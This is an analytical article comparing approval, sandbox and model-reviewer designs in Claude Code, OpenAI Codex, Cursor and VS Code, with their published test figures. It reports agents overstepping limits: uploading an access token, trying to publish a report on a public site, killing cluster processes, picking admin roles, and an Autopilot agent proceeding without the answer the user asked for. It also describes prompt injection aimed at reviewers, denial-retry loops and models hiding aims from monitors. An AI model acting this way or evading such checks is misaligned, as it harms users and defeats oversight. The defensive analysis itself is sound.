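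Anthropic has also described individual incidents. Before auto mode, one of its agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to change the structure of a live database. In August, Anthropic gave three examples of actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
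- In a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors in the middle of training jobs.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

These cases show that the reviewer can stop serious harm, including harm to people who never used the agent. But Anthropic selected the examples and did not say how many comparable actions got through.

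### Where human review still matters

In March, Anthropic said that whether a 17% miss rate was acceptable depended on the alternative. It said auto mode was a substantial improvement for someone in bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checked every action. Anthropic meant it for people who used bypass mode, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort. It also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

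Less than five months later, auto mode became the default for new users of both kinds. Anthropic now compared the reviewer with the average user, who approves nearly every prompt. In a later Anthropic test, the average user caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did. The comparison supports the change for inattentive users but doesn't answer the March point about careful ones, who now have to switch back to Manual mode to keep the protection they had. The August announcement still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. The documentation recommends auto mode for tasks whose general direction the user trusts and warns against using it to replace review of sensitive operations.

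Some companies may also have to change their rules. In InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode*, Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, pointed out that with auto mode "the AI is now the approver, not just the actor," while most governance documents still name a person as the approver.

On the day auto mode launched, Willison said he did not trust AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is non-deterministic, so the same kind of attack may fail once and succeed the next time. If each attempted leak had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the reviewer, as in the March figures, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 16% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are unlikely to be independent and an attacker must first redirect the agent. Willison wanted coding agents to run in a robust sandbox by default, because the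 operating system enforces a sandbox's limits the same way every time.

Anthropic's answers to such concerns have varied. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in the summer that almost everyone at the company used auto mode and that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and she promised to publish tests. But the company claimed less when an outside researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. It described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort reviewer and said that the real security boundary was operating-system isolation and network access control. Anthropic and Willison largely agree on that point. Claude Code users can combine the sandbox with auto mode.

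Willison also objected to the default exception for packages that the project already lists. If the list doesn't fix a version, the installer may fetch a newer one that an attacker has tampered with. An attack of this kind hit LiteLLM, a package for connecting to AI models, on the morning of the launch. The reviewer can't prevent this by comparing the command with the user's request, because installing the project's packages is an ordinary part of the work.

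## OpenAI Codex: sandbox first, then Auto-review

Willison wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default, and OpenAI's Codex does. Codex does most of its work within fixed limits without prompting the user, and has to ask only when it needs something beyond them. In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, a model reviewer that can answer those requests in the user's place. Auto-review has stayed optional, unlike Anthropic's auto mode.

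### From three settings to two controls

The command-line tool that OpenAI released in 2025 had one approval setting with three levels, according to PromptLayer's *Codex approval mode*. In `suggest`, the agent could read files but had to ask before changing them or running commands. In `auto-edit`, it had to ask only before running commands. In `full-auto`, it could change files and run commands without asking, inside a sandbox. FreeAcademy's *Approval Modes* lists `suggest` as the default, so new users had to approve every edit and command, as in Claude Code.

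The setting combined two decisions: what the agent could reach and when it had to ask. In the source code quoted in *Chapter 4*, a tutorial on the tool, a single function determined both whether to skip the prompt and whether to run the command in the sandbox. OpenAI later separated the two. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three sandbox modes (`read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`) and three approval policies (`untrusted`, `on-request` and `never`). The old levels correspond roughly to these combinations:

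| 2025 setting | Nearest later combination | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| `suggest` | `read-only` with `on-request` | Edits, commands and network access |
| `auto-edit` | `workspace-write` with `untrusted` | Commands outside a known-safe set |
| `full-auto` | `workspace-write` with `on-request` | Edits outside the project and network access |

Codex recommends the last combination for folders under version control and `read-only` elsewhere.

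*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since retired the middle option, `untrusted`, on 20 August 2026, and that sessions configured to use it now fail with an error. A developer who wants to approve a particular command that the sandbox allows must write a rule for it, or switch to `read-only` and approve far more commands. OpenAI was also removing the old `--full-auto` option. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reported its removal on 7 August, but the later post puts the final removal in a test version of release 0.152.0.

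### What the sandbox allows

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains the compromises behind Codex's defaults. Commands can write inside the project, except in folders such as `.git` and `.codex`. Without that exception, an agent could change Codex's own settings or plant a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically. Commands can read most files that the user can read, including many that contain access keys, because compilers and build tools depend on files all over the machine. Network access is off, so a command cannot upload what it has read, but it cannot download a package either.

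Codex enforces these limits with the operating system's own security features and runs commands in the user's existing environment. OpenAI chose this over containers and virtual machines because developers often customise their laptops in ways that take work to reproduce elsewhere.

The enforcement can have gaps. Vaughan reports that, before version 0.150.0, the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to a path when Codex could not determine whether its policy permitted it. They now block access in that case, as the macOS sandbox already did.

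### One request to leave the sandbox

OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review on 23 April. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox keeps the same limits, and the same actions need approval. Besides commands, these include edits outside the permitted folders, blocked network requests and visits to new websites in the agent's browser. Requests to operate other applications on the computer still go to the user.

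Suppose a user turns on Auto-review and asks Codex to "fix the failing test and push the change". The agent edits the code and runs the tests inside the sandbox, so no reviewer sees those steps. The push needs the network, so the agent asks to run it outside the sandbox. Codex sends the request to a second Codex agent, whose only job is to decide whether the action should run.

The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript. The transcript normally includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

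This is more than Claude Code's reviewer receives, since Anthropic removes the agent's text and the tool results. Codex's reviewer can therefore check whether a branch name came from the server's list or was the agent's guess. But hostile instructions in a tool result and misleading explanations from the agent can also reach the reviewer. OpenAI took at least one precaution while the feature was still experimental. In March 2026, the code change *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026) gave the reviewer the sandbox's actual reason for blocking a command and kept the agent's justification out of that field. Anthropic found that its reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it was given the full conversation. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether the same is true of Codex.

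The default policy targets four kinds of harm: sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and causing serious damage that may be irreversible. The reviewer also assesses how risky the action is and whether the user authorised it. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need sufficient user authorisation and must not match a deny rule. The policy denies critical-risk actions even if the user asked for them.

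In the example, the user asked for a push, so the reviewer should approve an ordinary one. If the server rejects that push because a colleague has pushed first, and the agent then asks to force it, the reviewer should deny the request. A forced push could destroy the colleague's work, and the user never mentioned overwriting anything.

Codex tells the agent why the reviewer denied the action and instructs it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or an indirect command. The agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. In this case, it could fetch the colleague's changes, combine them with its own and request another ordinary push. Anthropic gave Claude Code a similar instruction not to pursue a denied outcome and later withdrew it.

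If the review itself fails, for example because Codex cannot interpret the reviewer's answer, the action does not run. A timeout also blocks the action, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any result other than a denial resets the first count, so without the second limit an agent could continue indefinitely by mixing refused requests with acceptable ones. An agent would still trigger neither limit if every sixth request were denied, because any 50 consecutive reviews would contain at most nine denials.

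The user can override a denial by typing `/approve` and choosing the blocked action. This covers one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval. The reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### How 720 interruptions become three

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

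| When Codex interrupts the user | Interruptions per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| At every action | 10,000 |
| At every request to leave the sandbox | 720 |
| At every denial by Auto-review | 7 |
| Only when the agent finds no other way after a denial | 3 |

The sandbox alone reduces the interruptions by a factor of about 14. Auto-review, together with the agent's ability to recover from denials, reduces the remaining 720 to three, a factor of 240. This fits OpenAI's claim that sessions stop for human approval "roughly 200x less often" than under manual approval. But with only three interruptions left, one more would have made the factor 180, and one fewer 360. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and how the user configures the sandbox.

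The factor measures only convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would have reduced the 720 interruptions to zero. The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denied actions, or any of the 713 approved ones, were dangerous.

### What OpenAI's evaluation measured

To estimate how often Auto-review would block safe requests, OpenAI tested it on real requests from March 2026 that its employees had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% look like false alarms, but some may have been dangerous requests that an employee approved without noticing the problem.

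Real traffic contains few dangerous requests, so OpenAI used synthetic cases to test safety. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible operations. It missed 9.7%, compared with the 17% that Anthropic reported for its own reviewer in March. The two figures don't show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic's cases were real actions that somebody had noticed, while OpenAI's were synthetic. Trębacz and colleagues also don't say how many synthetic cases there were.

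OpenAI's main figure for prompt injection is that Auto-review caught 99.3% of attacks in three categories: running code from a remote source, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside service. A footnote gives a rate of 90.2% across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, which raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. If the test had only these five categories and they were equally large, Auto-review would have caught about 77% of the deletions and tampering.

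OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed those attacks because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. This is reasonable if an attack deletes a temporary file that the agent can easily recreate. But in a prompt injection the instruction comes from an attacker, and OpenAI says Auto-review should block instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's. A reviewer that allows a minor deletion may therefore have judged the damage correctly but overlooked who asked for it. Trębacz and colleagues don't separate these cases.

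OpenAI also reports that the reviewer scored 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench. The test counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even if the reviewer would let the harmful action through. Vaughan presents the score as the share of malicious behaviour that the reviewer catches, which would be a stricter measure.

The April version of Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and recognising what the user wanted, so a newer reviewer might score higher. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports a later test by Trajectory Labs, in which prompt injections against Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

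### Where Auto-review offers no protection

OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In tests by people and automated attackers, the reviewer sometimes approved commands it should have referred to the user. OpenAI was working on these cases but did not expect this kind of reviewer ever to provide firm guarantees.

Auto-review also does not review actions inside the sandbox, some of which can cause harm outside it later. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter that projects often keep in a folder Git ignores. An agent could add malicious code to a project's copy of Prettier without leaving the sandbox, and the change might not appear in Git's list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox.

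Commands that run outside the sandbox under an allow rule, such as the broad one for `python`, skip the reviewer too. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox or add narrow rules for routine commands.

OpenAI does not regard Auto-review as a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox without making a request. OpenAI says this risk calls for other safeguards, including monitoring the model's reasoning, which Auto-review never sees. The separate reviewer addresses the more ordinary risk that the main agent will treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, because OpenAI trains it to finish tasks. The reviewer has no task to finish, so it doesn't have the same incentive.

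### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

On 8 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex internally. It turns on Auto-review and allows only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, so employees cannot choose full access. These restrictions are part of a managed configuration that users cannot override.

The company also limits where Codex can connect. Its published example allows OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages, which reduces exposure to instructions planted on live pages. Command rules let Codex view pull requests and inspect servers outside the sandbox without approval, and can block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them.

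OpenAI widens the sandbox for its employees with a setting that lets Codex write to their `~/development` folder. This avoids many approval requests, but an agent working on one project can then damage every other project in that folder without a review.

OpenAI also records prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests. When security software flags something unusual on an employee's machine, an AI agent uses these logs to work out what the user wanted and what Codex did, and passes its analysis to the security team. This helps the team investigate, but only after the action has run.

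By late April, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's employees used in the Codex desktop app, but OpenAI's customers start with a different setup.

### Still an option for customers

Trębacz and colleagues introduced Auto-review as "a safer default for deploying coding agents", but OpenAI did not make it the default for customers. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, the default is "Ask for approval", which is always available. This mode uses the `workspace-write` sandbox and sends requests to the user. First-time users of the desktop app must enable Auto-review, now also called "Approve for me", in the settings before it appears in the permissions menu. The same applies to Full access. Enabling either mode doesn't select it or change existing chats.

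In August, OpenAI made Auto-review easier to use by adding a command-line option, `--approve-for-me`, which Vaughan says replaces three separate settings. It has also added command rules that let users require fresh human approval for some commands, according to a 5 November release note reproduced in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The notes reproduced there for the following two weeks include no change to the default.

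### Confirmation in OpenAI's general task agents

OpenAI also makes agents for work other than programming. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could use websites on a person's behalf, and OpenAI trained it to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases. Its successor in this role, ChatGPT Work, was released on 9 July 2026 and includes Codex technology. News Anyway's *ChatGPT Work Tips for Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work can carry out long sequences of steps without stopping for approval. On 25 August, OpenAI began letting it complete tasks on websites where the user has signed in, with confirmation prompts before consequential actions.

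A sandbox is less useful for this kind of work, because sending an email or booking a hotel always affects something outside the machine. OpenAI therefore bases approval mainly on the type and risk of an action. For connected apps such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything.
- It reads freely but asks before making changes.
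- It approves low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk ones may need confirmation or be refused.
- It performs every supported action without asking. The standard account-wide menu does not offer this level, though some individual apps do.

OpenAI also tells its models when to stop. On 29 October, it updated its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which the agent must propose limits before booking a business trip, such as $4,000 and 24 hours, and keep within them even if exceeding them would benefit the user. In another, a user tells the agent to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The agent may not invent a death in the family to qualify for an exemption, and must instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

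Payments have the strictest check. In November, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal assistants, called dots, make purchases for some US subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card before authorising each payment with a face or fingerprint scan. But Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that dots can also make approved purchases with cards saved on sellers' websites, so not every purchase goes through Wallet's biometric check.

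## Cursor: from running everything to a reviewer that reads the code

OpenAI's reviewer can look things up before it decides but rarely does. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets its reviewer open files because a command such as `python script.py` doesn't show what the script will do. The feature is called Auto-review, the same name OpenAI uses. Cursor released it on 29 May 2026 and immediately made it the default for new users, less than a year and a half after first letting its agent run commands without asking.

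### From YOLO mode to a sandbox

On 17 December 2024, Cursor introduced YOLO mode, which let the agent run terminal commands without asking for approval (Cursor, 2024). One release earlier, Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* had announced an early version of the agent that could use the terminal. Version 0.46 extended YOLO mode to tools from MCP servers, according to Cursor's *0.46.x · Changelog*, though the agent stopped after 25 tool calls until the user pressed "continue".

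Cursor's bypass mode is now called Run Everything. In May 2026, Cursor told users never to choose it. But since April, Cursor's command-line tool had been offering to make the mode permanent for people who used it repeatedly (*CLI Changelog*, 2026).

Users could also keep prompts on and write allow rules for the commands they trusted. In October 2025, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the company did not consider these rules a security control, because an agent might find a way around them. Some rules were also much broader than they looked. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives `zsh` and `find` as examples. `zsh` is a shell, so a rule for it allows any command. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them or run another program on them.

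Cursor added a sandbox, first on macOS with Cursor 2.0 and then on Linux and Windows, instead of building more detailed rules. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Haugland (2026) gives approval fatigue as the reason and says it gets worse when engineers run several agents at once and have to switch between the agents' prompts.

Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, but doesn't explain how Cursor made the comparison. Only a third of requests on supported systems ran with the sandbox, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox cut interruptions much more, by a factor of about 14, but relative to a hypothetical in which every action needed approval. Cursor's unsandboxed agents could already edit project files and run allowed commands without asking.

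Cursor also had to teach its agent to work with the sandbox. In tests, the agent kept retrying a command that the sandbox had blocked instead of asking for more access. Cursor changed the error messages to include the restriction responsible and, in some cases, a recommendation to request wider permissions. At that time, such requests went to the user.

### Three checks for one command

Cursor's *Run Modes* lists three modes. Run Everything lets every tool call run. Allowlist runs calls that match an allow rule, can run other shell commands in the sandbox, and requires user approval for the rest. Auto-review sends those remaining calls to a model reviewer instead.

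Cursor closed a fourth mode, Ask Every Time, to new users on 22 May 2026, a week before Auto-review came out. New users who know the workaround can still get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty.

Suppose a user in Auto-review mode asks the agent to load sample customers into a test database. The agent writes a script and issues the command `python import.py`.

1. Cursor first looks for a matching allow rule. If the user has one for `python`, the command runs immediately and skips the other two checks. Claude Code suspends rules this broad in auto mode, but *Run Modes* describes no similar precaution.
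2. If no rule matches, Cursor runs the command in the sandbox when it can. The script can write to the project and to temporary folders, but not to protected files such as Git hooks. In this example, the database is on a server that the sandbox doesn't allow, so the connection fails.
3. The agent asks to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and the request goes to the reviewer. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, the reviewer receives the call, the user's current request and any standing instructions. It opens `import.py`, finds the address of the live customer database where the test one should be, and blocks the call.

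The agent then receives an explanation and can correct the address and try again without involving the user. If it decides the original command makes sense anyway, Cursor shows the user a permission prompt. This makes the reviewer's decisions less final than those of Codex's reviewer, which refuses an action unless the user goes back and overrides the denial. Cursor's design also lets the agent choose which blocked actions the user hears about.

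The second check, the sandbox, allows more than Codex's sandbox, which has no network access by default. Cursor's first sandbox had none either, but the current default allows connections to dozens of sites that developers commonly use, including GitHub and the main package registries. An agent can therefore install a package without anyone reviewing the command.

Sandboxed commands can also read most files on the machine by default, including files outside the project. With these two defaults, a malicious install script could find an access key in the user's home folder and upload it to an attacker's GitHub account from inside the sandbox, without the reviewer ever seeing it. Since 1 October 2026, Cursor has had a setting, off by default, that makes the agent ask before it reads outside the project. On macOS and Linux, the setting also narrows what sandboxed commands can read.

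### What the reviewer gains by opening files

In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe how Cursor built the reviewer. They wanted it to be stricter the more serious a mistake would be, and to judge each action against what the user had asked for. The text of a command such as `python script.py` often isn't enough to make those judgments.

The reviewer is therefore a small agent with four read-only tools, for opening files, searching their contents, finding them by name and listing folders. Without these tools, the reviewer in the database example would have to guess or block every script it didn't recognise. Claude Code's reviewer never sees tool results, so it can't check a script that was already in the project. It can check one that the agent has just written, because the text is part of a tool call.

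Reading the script doesn't always show whether it is safe. A script can load other files or download more code when it runs, so the reviewer may have to read one file after another and still miss the harmful part.

The larger drawback is that the reviewer now reads text that an attacker may have written. A downloaded project could contain a script that uploads passwords, with a comment claiming that the user has already approved the upload. A careful reviewer would ignore the comment, but reviewers won't always be careful. Anthropic avoids this risk by withholding tool results from its reviewer. Cursor's design limits the damage because a deceived reviewer can only give a wrong verdict, though that verdict is usually what the attacker planted the text to get.

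Gomes and McPeak say they tested cases in which the agent might follow untrusted instructions. They don't say whether any of those instructions targeted the reviewer. That is a different test, because a reviewer that is good at detecting when someone has misled the agent may still be misled by a comment addressed to the reviewer.

A project can influence the reviewer more directly through a settings file called `permissions.json`, which holds standing instructions in plain English. One of Cursor's examples is "Every AWS CLI command should go through approval first." Instructions can also make the reviewer more permissive. Cursor combines the user's file with any that the project contains, so a stranger's project may include its own instructions on what to allow. Companies can prevent this by setting instructions for the whole team, which replace both files.

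In late June, Cursor also began letting the reviewer read the skills and custom commands (stored instructions for the agent) that a user invokes, so that it could consider them before deciding whether a call needs approval. This helps when a one-word command stands for a page of instructions, but people often install skills that somebody else wrote.

### Twelve hours of sessions and some invented dangers

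The reviewer has to answer before the tool call can run, so Cursor wanted a small, fast model. Gomes and McPeak found that models set to reason less were not always faster. A model that had trouble interpreting the policy or the command could take longer, write more, and reach a worse answer. Cursor settled on a small model with enough reasoning to reach a clear decision. By November 2026 it was using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku as a fallback.

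To test the reviewer on ordinary work, Cursor began with about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions. It removed repeated common actions and labelled the remaining 6,122 rows. That is more than 500 rows per hour, so the sessions probably came from many people working at the same time.

Removing duplicates makes a test set more varied, but the results may no longer reflect how often developers run each command. A harmless command run 300 times may count the same as one run once. Gomes and McPeak don't publish a false-alarm rate, but one measured this way could differ considerably from the rate users experience.

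Twelve hours of normal work also contains few disasters, so Cursor generated more cases in which the agent might read secrets, touch live data, follow untrusted instructions or cause large side effects. It ran all the cases through the same system that serves users, including the step in which the reviewer opens files. Whenever Cursor changed the categories of behaviour the reviewer should recognise, it had to relabel or rebuild the test set because the old labels reflected the old policy.

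Cursor also ran the same case several times to see whether the verdict changed. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the developers usually concluded that the policy or the prompt was too vague, and tightened it.

Unstable verdicts matter more when an agent can retry a blocked action than when the reviewer decides only once. A reviewer that blocks a dangerous action 40% of the time may stop a persistent agent much less often than that.

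### Early use, and the missing miss rate

Most actions never reach the reviewer, because an allow rule or the sandbox covers them. The reviewer blocked about 4% of the actions that did reach it, according to Gomes and McPeak. About 7% of chats in Auto-review mode had at least one interruption. Their post came out in the week of the launch, so the figures describe early use.

The 7% figure suggests that Auto-review rarely interrupts people. Gomes and McPeak compare it with the roughly 40% of actions that had previously been blocked for some enterprise customers, but the 7% is a share of chats, not actions. A chat can contain dozens of actions, so blocking 40% of them would have interrupted nearly every chat. The improvement for those customers may therefore be larger than a drop from 40% to 7%. However, Cursor chose these customers as an example, and the post doesn't explain what had been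 blocking their actions.

Neither figure shows whether the reviewer catches dangerous actions, just as the approval rates don't show whether human users do. The 4% is a rough upper limit on false alarms, since the reviewer can't wrongly block more actions than it blocks in total.

Cursor had the labelled cases needed to calculate its reviewer's miss rate, but Gomes and McPeak don't give one, and the company doesn't appear to have published one since. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported how many test cases their reviewers missed, although those tests had limits. People choosing between the three products can compare how often each one interrupts, but they can't tell how much danger Cursor's reviewer lets through.

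Cursor later made Auto-review stricter about deletions, according to its release notes. Auto-review now asks for approval when a deletion's target could differ from what the command appears to name. For example, `rm -rf $BUILD/*` normally empties a build folder, but if `BUILD` has no value, the command starts deleting from the top of the disk. It is unclear from the notes whether an accident prompted the change.

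### Best effort, and on by default

When Cursor released Auto-review, it described the feature as a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and advised people who wanted strict control to use Allowlist and approve calls themselves. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* describes allow rules the same way and warns that prompt injection or a determined agent might get around them. *Run Modes* nevertheless calls Auto-review the safest useful setup for most people. Both positions can hold if most people would otherwise approve everything, but Cursor has not published any measurements of its own users' attention.

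A later edition of Cursor's *Agent Security* still states that terminal commands need the user's approval by default. This is no longer true for new users, because Auto-review can run many commands without that approval.

For firm limits, Cursor recommends hooks, which are scripts that a company writes and Cursor runs at set points, such as before each command. A hook gives the same result every time, but it can match text as literally as an allow rule does. Cursor's sample hook for blocking Git checks whether the command contains `git` followed by a space, so it would stop `git push` but miss `python deploy.py`, even if that script pushes the code.

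Existing users kept their old mode at first, but Cursor soon began steering them towards Auto-review. *Run mode not respected* (Boudreaux), a complaint from a user of a June 2026 release, reports that permission prompts had gained a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Clicking Run to approve a single command also switched his general setting from Allowlist to Auto-review. Cursor replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" and accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent.

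Cursor argues for Auto-review on the grounds that people no longer read approval prompts carefully. By that reasoning, an approval prompt is a poor place to ask them to give up approving commands. Once a user unticks the box, it stays unticked, and users who overlooked it can switch back in the settings.

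## VS Code and Google Antigravity: several levels of autonomy for the user to choose

Microsoft's VS Code and Google's Antigravity also offer model reviewers, but unlike Cursor, neither uses one by default. Users instead choose from settings that range from requiring approval for most actions to requiring it for none. Both companies have renamed and rearranged these settings several times, which has caused some confusion about what new users get by default.

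### VS Code's permission levels

VS Code's main agent is GitHub Copilot, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. In July 2025, Microsoft let users approve selected terminal commands in advance. By September, organisations and individuals could turn that feature on or off (GitHub, 2025). In early March 2026, GitHub added the chat commands `/autoApprove` and `/yolo`, which turn on automatic approval of every tool call, and suggested using them with the sandbox (GitHub, 2026).

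Days later, VS Code 1.111 added a menu to the chat box that let users choose a level of autonomy for each session. GitHub (2026) listed three levels: Default Approvals, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. By November, Microsoft had renamed the first two, added a level with a model reviewer and turned Autopilot into a separate agent mode.

| March 2026 | November 2026 | Tool calls that need approval | Questions from the agent |
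|---|---|---|---|
| Default Approvals | Manual (default) | The user decides | The user answers |
| No equivalent | Assisted | A model decides, and the user sees any call it does not approve | The user answers |
| Bypass Approvals | Allow all | They run | The user answers |
| Autopilot (preview) | Autopilot, an agent mode | They run | The agent answers |

Manual runs common read-only commands without a prompt but requires approval for risky ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. Users can approve an action once or for longer, and the longer approvals are often narrow. For example, approving `https://example.com` does not cover `https://sub.example.com`. File approvals can be much wider, since the folder option may cover the whole Git repository.

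Users can also write a rule that makes VS Code ask before running a particular command, but Microsoft says Copilot can approve a sandboxed or read-only command before VS Code checks the rules. With the sandbox on, `rm` may therefore delete project files without a prompt, even if a rule requires one.

The default also depends on where the agent works. In VS Code's Agents window, users can give an agent its own worktree, a second working copy of the project linked to the same Git repository. These sessions always use Allow all. A worktree keeps the agent's edits separate from the user's, but it is a folder on the same machine, so a command run there can still reach the user's other files unless the sandbox is on.

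### How Autopilot keeps going

An agent that no longer needs approval can still stop to ask a question or end its work too early by mistake. Autopilot runs every tool call without approval, and it also answers the agent's questions and keeps the agent working until it judges the task complete.

David Ramel tried the March levels on an editorial job in Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts*. The agent had to fetch a blog post, write a 700-word article, find a software repository to link to and check the word count with scripts. Under Default Approvals, it stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another. Bypass Approvals and Autopilot removed those stops.

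To compare Bypass Approvals with Autopilot, Ramel told the agent to ask him which repository to link if it found more than one. Under Bypass Approvals, it asked and waited. Under Autopilot, it also asked, but went ahead without him while he was briefly distracted. Its displayed reasoning mentioned both his explicit request to pause and an automated message telling it to make a good decision and keep working. It linked two repositories, one of them archived.

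The user had told the agent to ask, but Autopilot led it to continue without an answer. This was one informal test of a preview, and little was at stake. The same behavior could matter more in a task like the branch clean-up in Anthropic's incident log, where an agent on Autopilot could choose which branches to delete and delete them without approval.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, has separate options for different kinds of autonomy. With `--allow-all`, tool calls run without approval, but the agent still stops to ask questions. With `--no-ask-user`, the agent doesn't ask questions, but it still doesn't continue through successive steps on its own. Autopilot mode makes it continue but doesn't by itself grant any permissions.

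GitHub presents that last limit as a safety benefit, but when a user enters autopilot mode, Copilot CLI recommends enabling all permissions. With limited permissions, it automatically denies any request that needs approval, which may leave the task unfinished. Users who follow the recommendation are in bypass mode. They can cap how many times the agent continues, which limits the cost of an endless loop but not the damage from a single command.

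The agent may also misjudge whether it has finished. In an experimental feature called Advanced Autopilot, a small, separate model reads the conversation after each turn and makes that decision instead. According to Techzine, Advanced Autopilot stops after at most three iterations. The separate model judges only whether the task is complete, so it doesn't check safety as a model reviewer does.

### What version 1.124 switched on

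Microsoft's release highlights for VS Code 1.124, reproduced in Neowin's *Microsoft releases Visual Studio Code 1.124 with smarter autonomous AI agents*, described Autopilot as "enabled by default" and better at recognising when a task was done. It is unclear from this wording whether new sessions had stopped asking for approval. Techzine's June 2026 report that the release enabled Autopilot "by default for all users" suggests that they had.

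Microsoft most likely made Autopilot available to everyone without making it the starting level for sessions. In March, Ramel had to turn on the setting `chat.autopilot.enabled` before he could select Autopilot. A different setting, `chat.permissions.default`, determines the starting level, and Techzine notes that users choose this themselves. Even Hill, in *Visual Studio Code 1.124 enables autonomous AI agents by default with Autopilot*, describes Autopilot as a level "that you can pick".

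Other evidence supports this reading. GitHub (2026) summarised the June releases without mentioning a change to the starting level. VS Code also shows a warning the first time a user selects Autopilot, which would make little sense if every session already used it. According to Microsoft's November documentation, new sessions start in Manual unless the user or organisation has set another default.

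### Assisted permissions

VS Code asks the user when the model reviewer in Assisted, which Microsoft calls an LLM judge, doesn't approve a call. Claude Code and Codex normally return the refusal to the agent instead.

In VS Code, each false alarm interrupts the user, so a very strict judge would bring back many of the prompts it was meant to replace. But the user decides the doubtful cases and, with fewer prompts overall, may pay more attention to them. This is less useful when the user is away from the computer, because the agent has to wait.

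Microsoft warns that the judge can make mistakes, but its permissions guide gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate and doesn't describe what information the judge receives. Users therefore have less basis for deciding whether to trust it than they do with the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, whose makers have published test results.

Assisted is unavailable in sessions that use VS Code's older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027. Only those sessions use the two-step approval for web pages. In the newer Copilot sessions, users can approve fetches from a particular site once, for the session, or permanently.

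### What administrators can prevent

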